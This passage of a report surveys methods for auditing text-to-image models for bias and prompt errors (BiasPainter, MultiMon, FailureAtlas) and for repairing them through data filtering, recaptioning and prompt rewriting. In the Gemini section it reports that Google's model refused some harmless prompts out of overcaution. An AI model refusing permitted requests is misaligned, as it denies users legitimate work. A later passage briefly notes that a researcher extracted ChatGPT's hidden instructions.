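Five annotators checked 300 pairs of photographs, and the software agreed with them 90.8% of the time. For age and skin tone, the sample contained only pairs with large changes or almost none, so accuracy on borderline pictures is probably lower. The brightness measure can also raise false alarms, because a taxi driver's face looks darker in a dark car, whatever the driver's race. Most of the models made people look younger when the prompt included the word "childish", which is arguably what the user asked for.

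### The same test on newer editors

A model that returned every image unedited would pass BiasPainter's test perfectly, because the people in the images would not change. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by also scoring whether the requested edit was made. Three open models each edited 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. Each portrait was edited with 20 prompts about jobs and situations such as using a wheelchair, for a total of 5,040 edits across the three models. Two judge models scored each edit from 1 to 5 on five properties.

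| Model | Requested edit (5 is best) | Skin tone (3 is unchanged, higher is lighter) | Race (1 is unchanged) | Gender (1 is unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.58 | 3.70 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 4.65 | 3.52 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.85 | 3.51 | 1.38 | 1.28 |

Step1X-Edit changed people's race least, but it followed the instructions least well. According to the judges, the models lightened the skin in 62% to 71% of pictures. The rate was 72% to 75% for Black and Indian people and 44% for white people. The judges saw a change of race in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of white people.

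People saw roughly a third as much lightening as the judges did. On 500 pictures that both rated, the judges' average skin-tone scores for the three models were between 3.46 and 3.64, while people's were between 3.18 and 3.22. People also found that skin tone changed more for some racial groups than for others, so the disparity seems real, though its size is doubtful. The test used only one portrait per combination and one seed per model, and some of the differences could come from the lighting in particular photographs.

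In a supplementary test with 50 job prompts, each paired with a photograph of a man and one of a woman, FLUX.2-dev shifted the result towards the stereotyped gender 84% of the time and Qwen's model did so 86% of the time. The problem that BiasPainter found in 2024 therefore persists.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most of the models it tested carried out edits about equally well for men and women and for lighter and darker skin. But they made more unrequested changes when editing men, and in one of the two datasets dark-skinned men fared worst with every model. Older faces also tended to fare worse. A test that checked only whether the edit succeeded would have missed all three differences.

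### Finding prompts that the text encoder confuses

If a text encoder turns two prompts into the same list of numbers, the image model can't tell them apart. When the prompts call for different pictures, at least one of the results has to be wrong. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built a search on this observation, called MultiMon:

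1. It takes a large collection of captions and compares every pair with two encoders. One is CLIP, and the other is a language-only encoder that serves as a reference.
2. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP considers most similar, among those that the reference encoder considers different.
3. GPT-4 reads these pairs and describes the general failures behind them, such as "ignores quantifiers".
4. GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", and the program checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

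The search found 14 general failures, including negation, numbers, spatial relations, and who does what to whom. For 12 of them, CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. Without the 150 pairs, GPT-4 named only 2 of the 14, so it wasn't just repeating text about CLIP from its training data.

Two of the researchers checked whether confused encodings led to wrong pictures by labelling pictures from Midjourney and three versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which prompt pairs came from the search. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of pairs from the same process without the search. Some pairs are false alarms because one picture can fit both prompts. For example, a photograph of a wind turbine may look the same whether the turbine is turning or at rest.

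The search takes very little compute because it needs no images. Ten thousand captions form about 50 million pairs, but the encoders process each caption only once. The errors it finds depend on the captions, however. With captions from COCO, it found confusion about time but not numbers, and with another collection it found the opposite.

Newer systems often use encoders other than CLIP. Tong and colleagues tried 27 of their published examples on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder is secret. About 70% still failed. The examples had already produced striking errors elsewhere, so the rate for ordinary pairs is probably lower. Running the whole search on T5 turned up eight failures, including errors with ambiguous pronouns, which the search on CLIP had not found. Outsiders can't run the search on an encoder they can't access, but they can test the system with pairs that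 confuse a public encoder.

FailureAtlas extends the search from encodings to finished pictures. It has the image model draw each of 758 things 25 times, then adds one attribute to the prompt, then two. A judge model picks the best description of each picture from several options, and a combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers are right. If the image model fails at "dog", the search skips "jumping dog", so it records only the simplest prompt that causes each failure. A small network also learns to predict where the next failures will be.

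In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Chen and colleagues found 247,430 failures among 439,467 prompts. Only 162 of those failures involved a thing without attributes. Smaller trials on newer models found errors with specific colours. Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw a pink tomato as red, though it could draw a purple one. Flux.1 could make a camera other colours but often failed to make it grey, an error people would be unlikely to think of testing for.

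### Coverage and false alarms

The human checks in this table measure different things, so the percentages don't rank the methods.

| Method | What it can discover | Human check | Main false alarms | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBias | Any skewed property that a language model proposes | Agreed on direction in 67% of cases | Judge errors; properties that are uneven in reality | 1,000 per property |
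| TIBET | The same, for a single prompt | Ratings correlated with scores at 0.51 | Judge errors | 48 per prompt, including each counterfactual |
| Counterfactual prompts | Side effects of changing one detail | None reported | Chance; real differences between groups | 96 per pair |
| BiasPainter | Words that change gender, age or skin tone | Agreed on 90.8% of mostly clear cases | Lighting; words that imply a change | 12,312 per model |
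| MultiMon | Meanings that the encoder confuses | Errors in 80% of pairs | Pairs that one picture can satisfy | None for the search |
| FailureAtlas | Things and attributes that the model draws badly | Agreed with the judge on 96% of things and 84% of attributes | Attributes that the judge misreads | About 11 million for a full search |

OpenBias and TIBET cover the widest range of social and visual skews, but they miss any property that the language model doesn't propose. BiasPainter tests many words but checks only three properties, so it would miss the nurse's uniform. It also needs a starting photograph, so it can't show what a model draws from a prompt alone. MultiMon and FailureAtlas find departures from the prompt, so they are of little use for detecting stereotypes.

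Like audits with many comparisons, large searches turn up some skews by chance. Suppose a model chose each person's gender at random with equal odds, and a tester drew ten pictures for each of 1,000 prompts. About 21 prompts would give nine or more people of the same gender, and a search that reported only the most extreme prompts would report those. Retesting them with new seeds removes most such cases. FailureAtlas is vulnerable instead to consistent judging mistakes. A judge that always misread one attribute could create a false failure for hundreds of things at once, while scattered mistakes would rarely push a well-drawn combination below 80%.

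### Connecting a discovered error to the training data

None of these searches shows why an error occurs. Seo and colleagues say that finding the source of the lighter skin in their edits would require experiments that vary the training data, the later tuning and the way the model generates pictures.

After finding a skew, the next step is to measure the same property in the training pictures. OpenBias makes this fairly easy because its judge can answer the same questions about real pictures. A tester could use the judge to apply Seshadri and colleagues' comparison to nurses, using LAION pictures whose captions don't state a gender. If the judge often mislabels male nurses as women, it may do so in both the training pictures and the generated ones, which makes the comparison more reliable than either figure alone.

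Chen and colleagues tried something similar for failed objects. They estimated how often each thing and attribute occurs in LAION-2B from a random sample of one million pairs, and found that the ones Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly were rarer on average. There were exceptions, such as badminton, which was fairly common but still came out distorted. They attribute a failure to scarce data if the concept's frequency is below a set fraction of the average. But in a dataset with a long tail, most concepts are below the average, including many that the model draws well. The sample is also small, since a combination with 2,000 examples in LAION-2B would appear in it about once.

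To test what causes these errors, researchers would still need to retrain the model in a controlled way, for example with more pictures of male nurses or badminton, and then rerun the prompts that the search found. For the failures that MultiMon found, they would probably need to change the encoder's training data. If CLIP gives "a few books" and "many books" almost the same numbers, training an image model on more pictures of bookshelves won't help much unless its encoder also changes.

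## What happens when the data or the prompts are repaired

Repairing a fault in the training data can also test whether that fault caused an error, if nothing else changes. But training a large model twice is expensive, so developers usually change the data, captions, text encoder and later tuning all at once, which leaves it unclear which change caused any improvement.

### Removing pictures

In 2022, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a controlled comparison in which OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on all of the data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on all of the data produced more images of men than of women, and the model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

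The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, making the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter may have been biased. The company had set the filter to catch nearly all forbidden pictures, accepting many false alarms, so most of the 5% of pictures it removed were harmless.

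These figures are too small to explain the change in the generated CEOs on their own. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 48% of their combined total afterwards (0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94)). The filter may have removed many more women from the training pictures of CEOs, or guidance may have enlarged a small shift. OpenAI gives no counts for the generated CEOs, so the size of the change is uncertain.

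To undo the shift, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and computed

*weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)*

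A picture that the classifier rates as 80% likely to come from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept the classifier crude so that it would respond to broad kinds of picture. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would have given every remaining picture the same weight, so the weighting would have corrected nothing.

With the weights applied, "woman" was about 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" about 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's post swaps the two words, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the right order.) OpenAI then trained the filtered model further with the weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias, the model's pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's. This is good evidence that filtering had caused the extra skew, but it doesn't explain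 why the unfiltered model also drew more male CEOs than female ones.

OpenAI also tested the effect of duplicates. It prompted a model with 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred pictures that copied the originals. Every copied picture had many near-duplicates in the data, such as the same drawing of a clock showing different times. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI trained one model on the full dataset and another on the smaller one, with identical settings, and people slightly preferred the second model's pictures. When the company repeated the 50,000-caption search on a model trained on the smaller dataset, it found no copies, so the true rate is probably below 0.006%.

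Near-duplicates therefore seem to have caused most of the copying in this model. But almost all the copied pictures were simple graphics, so simplicity probably mattered too, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' results on prototypical examples suggest.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for specific kinds of harmful picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) credits this change with reducing the model's bias against drawing women, but gives no figures. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. But when OpenAI later tested DALL·E 3 on prompts such as "a doctor", 86% of the people were men. Both results can be right because users in the trial chose their own prompts, so a before-and-after comparison needs to use the same prompts each time.

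### Better captions

In the experiments with coloured shapes, models could not reliably draw a property on request if their training captions had left it out. The usual repair is to have an image-captioning model write more detailed captions. OpenAI made this method well known with DALL·E 3 in 2023. DALL·E 3 follows prompts more closely than DALL·E 2, but it also had different filters and more training data, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the captions helped.

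New captions can also introduce errors. If the captioning model doesn't recognise a regional lute and writes "a guitar", the pictures of the lute remain in the dataset but the image model no longer learns the instrument's name. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this. Meituan, the Chinese company that developed the open model LongCat-Image, first had other models identify any famous people, species, brands and written text in each picture, then gave this information to the captioning models.

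Each picture received four captions, ranging from a list of the main things in it to a full description. Training used the fullest caption 65% of the time and the shortest 5% of the time. The team reports no comparison between image models trained with and without these captions, so the captions' contribution to the final result is unknown.

Detailed training captions don't match the prompts of users, who often type only a few words. LongCat-Image therefore expands short prompts before generating an image. A developer who improves the captions may then also change the prompts, which makes it harder to tell which repair worked.

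### Adding rare material

Chinese writing has about 3,000 common characters and more than 5,000 rare ones that seldom appear in photographs. Meituan's team generated over 10 million pictures of text on simple backgrounds such as paper and blackboards. During training, they checked which characters their model got wrong and showed it those more often. They stopped using the generated pictures near the end of the initial training, because the plain backgrounds were making the model's pictures look less natural.

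They then tested the model on 8,105 characters, one per picture, and judged the results with text-recognition software. The table shows the share of characters each model wrote correctly, by official tier.

| Model | Most common characters | Less common | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Image | 98.7% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 94.8% | 41.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.5% | 37.1% | 6.1% |
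| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 83.5% | 31.3% | 4.1% |

LongCat-Image's lead is largest for the rarest characters, as expected if the main problem had been too few examples. Qwen-Image's developers had also generated pictures of text, so such pictures probably help with rare characters only if those characters appear in them often enough.

However, the team did not report a version trained without the generated training pictures, and it had made two other changes, either of which could explain part of the lead. LongCat-Image's text encoder reads quoted text one character at a time, which makes spelling easier to learn. In the last stage of training, the model was also rewarded when text-recognition software could read what it had written. To test whether the generated training pictures contributed, the team could leave a random half of the rare characters out of them and change nothing else. If the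 pictures were responsible for the lead, the model should still fail on most of the omitted characters.

For other rare concepts, the developers trained small add-ons to the model, known as LoRA adapters, on the few pictures available of each. They then used the adapters to generate more pictures and mixed a small share of these into the training data. They write that this improved rare categories, but give no figures.

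*LongCat-Next* (2026), another Meituan model, relies on reweighting. It sorted about 300 million pictures into millions of clusters with similar content, removed near-copies from the crowded clusters, and used a power law to sample sparse ones, such as those of rare plants or scientific instruments, more often. If a cluster's share of training were proportional to the square root of its size, for example, a cluster of a million guitars would appear only 100 times as often as a cluster of 100 lutes, instead of 10,000 times.

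Reweighting the lute pictures helps if the model draws lutes badly because they make up a small share of its training. It can't show the model a side of the instrument that is missing from all 100 pictures, and it repeats each picture more often, which could make the model more likely to copy them. A run without the reweighting would help to show whether the share of lute pictures or their number matters more, but the account of this step doesn't include one.

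A much smaller study did include controls. Ji and Adar (2025), in *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs*, chose 60 topics of moderate popularity, such as particular birds, buildings and pastries. GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice quiz about how each one looks. The same model then took the quiz while looking at a picture, and the picture's score was the share of questions it answered correctly. Ji and Adar then trained LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few photographs of each topic:

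| Photographs added | Average score of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| 15 chosen at random | 46.7% |
| The 2 with the best quiz scores | 50.0% |
| The 15 with the best quiz scores | 55.0% |

Real photographs of the topics averaged 69.2%. Adding even random photographs clearly helped, so the original model lacked something that 15 pictures could supply. Its training data may have included too few examples, or many with captions that didn't name the subject. The extra gain from choosing good photographs is less certain, because the same quiz was used to select the photographs and score the results.

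Ji and Adar also found almost no relationship between the original model's score for a topic and the number of photographs of it on Wikimedia Commons (*r* = 0.135). This is only weak evidence against the trend that Udandarao and colleagues found. Commons isn't the model's training data, and the study excluded very popular topics and those with fewer than 30 photographs, which would hide much of any trend.

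### Supplying reference pictures

Developers can also give a model new information without retraining it. *World-To-Image* describes a system built around OmniGen2, an image model that accepts reference pictures. OmniGen2 draws a picture from the user's prompt. A language model then examines the result and rewords the prompt, searches the web for pictures of an unfamiliar concept, or does both. The system tries again, normally twice at most, and keeps the best picture.

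The table gives another language model's ratings, out of 100, of how accurately the pictures matched the prompts. The niche prompts mix distinct concepts or mention people and events from after 2024. The ordinary prompts come from two collections of users' prompts.

| Prompts | OmniGen2 alone | With a tool that only rewrites text | With the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 75.5 | 79.0 | 86.8 |
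| Ordinary (DiffusionDB) | 81.9 | 82.8 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary (Lexica) | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.8 |

The full system gained 11.3 points on the niche prompts, which is consistent with some of the requested things being absent from OmniGen2's training data. But it also gained 5.5 and 6.2 points on ordinary prompts, where few concepts should be missing from that data. Some of the improvement probably comes from better wording and choosing the best of several pictures, which would help with any prompt.

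The ratings also depend on more than knowledge. Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, can't have learned about anything that happened after 2024, yet it scored 79.4 on the niche prompts without help, higher than OmniGen2.

Even if the whole gain came from the reference pictures, it wouldn't prove a gap in the training data. A picture of a lute helps a model that has never seen one, but it also helps a model that has seen thousands and doesn't connect them with the word "lute". Cazzaniga's clock test had the same limitation. Testers could instead describe the lute in words, without naming it or attaching a picture. If the model drew it correctly, the name would be the more likely problem. If it failed, a gap would be more plausible, though the model might also have misunderstood the description.

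For events from after a model's training, a gap is certain. The open question is how much of the error it explains.

### A correction that produced new errors

OpenAI and Google have both tried to counter skewed pictures of people without rebalancing the training data. In July 2022, OpenAI added a step to DALL-E 2 for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The size of that increase depends on the starting rate, since rises from 1% to 12% and from 8% to 96% would both fit.

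Google's attempt had a worse outcome. In February 2024, it added a feature to its Gemini app that created pictures of people using the image model Imagen 2. Users soon complained that the feature seemed to refuse to draw white people. They also complained about historically false pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). On 22 February, Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) that Google had paused the feature.

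Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, giving two causes. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably want to see more than one ethnic group, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

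Nobody outside Google can check this account fully, but it fits the pictures. Photographs and paintings of Vikings or of German soldiers in the Second World War would push a model towards showing white people, so skewed data is unlikely to have caused the inaccurate pictures. An auditor who saw only the pictures and assumed that their unusual proportions came from the training data would have been wrong. Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both.

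The case also shows why developers need to test a repair on prompts it should not affect, as OpenAI later did with prompts about the founding fathers.

### Prompt rewriting

OpenAI has documented how it used prompt rewriting to vary the people in DALL·E 3's pictures. When a user's request was vague, ChatGPT wrote a more detailed prompt, and OpenAI tuned its instructions to include more diverse descriptions of people. The company scored how well the rewritten prompts met its own guidelines:

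| Instructions to ChatGPT | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 60.8 |
| Tuned | None | 64.0 |
| Original | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned | A specially trained GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

This is a proper comparison with and without each change, but it covers only the prompts, not the pictures. The second rewriting step made more difference than the tuned instructions. OpenAI launched without that step, partly because it would have slowed the system. Early versions also rewrote prompts too heavily, adding people to scenes or giving human features to nonhuman things.

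*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an account of instructions that a researcher extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. They told the model to specify people's gender and ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with equal probability. The rule was gone a month later. The article also cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatic prompt rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task by 58%, so a step that helps with vague prompts can hurt when users know exactly what they want.

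OpenAI's system still rewrote prompts in November 2026. The company's developer guide, *Image generation*, states that when a chat model calls the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". Developers can read the revised prompt in the response. In the guide's example, a user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. The guide doesn't mention race or gender, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI still uses rewriting to vary the people in pictures.

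Outsiders who can see the revised prompts can trace some errors to their source. A tester could request "an engineer" 100 times and count how many revised prompts specify a man. If 80 did, the chat model would be adding the gender. If none did and 80 of the pictures still showed men, the cause would lie in the image model or a later step. OpenAI's guide to its image models also describes how to call the image model without a chat model. Testers could compare those pictures with the first set, provided that prompts sent this way aren't also rewritten out of sight.

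### Text encoders and the loss of variety

A text encoder can cause errors that better training pictures won't fix. LongCat-Image's developers replaced the commonly used CLIP and T5 encoders with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text, mainly to improve the handling of Chinese text. If a model with the new encoder draws a Chinese festival correctly, the improvement over older models may come from the encoder rather than from better training pictures.

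Encoders might also apply one person's description to another. OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and changed only the man's description. When he was "Asian", the woman tended to look Asian too, but calling him "African" didn't have the same effect. The example doesn't show whether the encoder applied the man's description to both people or the training pictures more often showed Asian musicians together.

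Tuning for attractive pictures is another possible cause, because it can make a model's output less varied. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, measured variety indirectly. They used 13 open models from 2022 to 2025 to generate 500 pictures for each of 200 categories, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", with only the category's name as the prompt. They then trained a classifier on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs, since a classifier trained on only one kind of goldfish should struggle to recognise others.

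| Pictures used to train the classifier | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised nearly all of that model's other pictures but few real photographs, because its training pictures were too much alike or too different from photographs. Accuracy on real photographs didn't fall steadily with newer image models, since classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL both scored 30.5%, below the one trained on the later Stable Diffusion 3.

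When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used detailed descriptions of real photographs as prompts, the generated pictures covered more of the range found in real ones, and the classifiers improved. The newer models can therefore draw many kinds of scene that they don't produce from a short prompt, which is evidence that a gap in the data isn't the main cause of the lost variety. One possible cause is training on long captions, which might leave a model producing a narrow range of pictures when the prompt is a single word.

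Longer prompts barely improved fine textures, and part of the problem comes from image compression rather than the training data. The team passed real photographs through the autoencoder that Flux uses to compress pictures, then trained a classifier on the output. Accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.6% on whole pictures, but from 51.6% to 37.7% when the classifier could use only fine detail. Rebalancing the data or rewriting the captions would not restore this lost detail.

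Adamkiewicz and colleagues say the newer models have collapsed towards a narrow, attractive style. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning for attractiveness, because the models also differ in data, captions, encoders and size. Some of the loss comes from making models faster. SDXL-Turbo, which needs only a few sampling steps, scored 10.3%, about a third as much as the slower Stable Diffusion XL. *LongCat-Next* warns that selecting attractive training pictures may also narrow the output before any tuning begins.

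Researchers could use LongCat-Image to test the effect of tuning, because Meituan has released versions from before and after the final stages of training. They would give both versions the same short prompts and sampler settings, since the settings can also change the results. If the earlier version drew many kinds of goldfish and the finished one drew only a few, the final stages would be responsible. If both drew the same few, the cause would probably lie earlier, for example in the team's decision to discard pictures with low aesthetic scores.
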